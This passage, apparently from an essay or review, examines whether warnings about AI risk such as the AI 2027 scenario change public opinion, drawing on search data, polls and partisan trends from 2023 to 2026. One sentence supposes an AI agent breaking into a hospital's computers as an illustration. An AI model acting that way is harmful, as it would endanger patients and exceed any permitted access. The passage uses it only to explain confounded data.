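Trippenbach and colleagues assert that brief media attention to *AI 2027* did not lead to public action. They suggest, without having tested this on readers, that the scenario feels unrealistic to people who have no intuition for exponential growth. Their evidence on public engagement in general comes from internet searches. Search interest in "AI extinction" stayed very low, and interest in "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a reasonable sign of curiosity, but someone who reads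 a long scenario and then argues about it with a colleague may never search for either phrase. The scenario could also have influenced a few hundred officials without noticeably changing national search data.

Opinion trends can't show whether warnings persuade people, because real events change public opinion and the audience for warnings at the same time. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and within a week more people are worried about AI, journalists are quoting *AI 2027*, and thousands are reading it for the first time. The break-in caused the rise in both worry and readership. The added worry may not come from persuasion, since people may simply have learned something about the technology from the break-in.

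Several such causes coincided in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after warnings from industry figures, in which about two thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's poll followed warnings about rogue agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came at the end of a week of such warnings. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that by October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Yet 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since Quinnipiac asked in March.

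Public concern about extinction from AI doesn't always rise after a famous warning. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, according to YouGov (2023). The next month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov asked again in November, 43% were concerned. The statement may still have had an effect, since concern could have fallen further without it as people got used to chatbots.

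A national average can also hide different trends among groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents and could read the same books, so the difference probably lies in whom they trust or in what their own politicians say about AI. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A year earlier, Eom and colleagues had found almost no gap between the parties, though on a differently worded question. If AI is becoming a partisan subject, warnings will reach more people who have already made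 up their minds, and the openness of newcomers at Harvard may be a poor guide to how later audiences will react.
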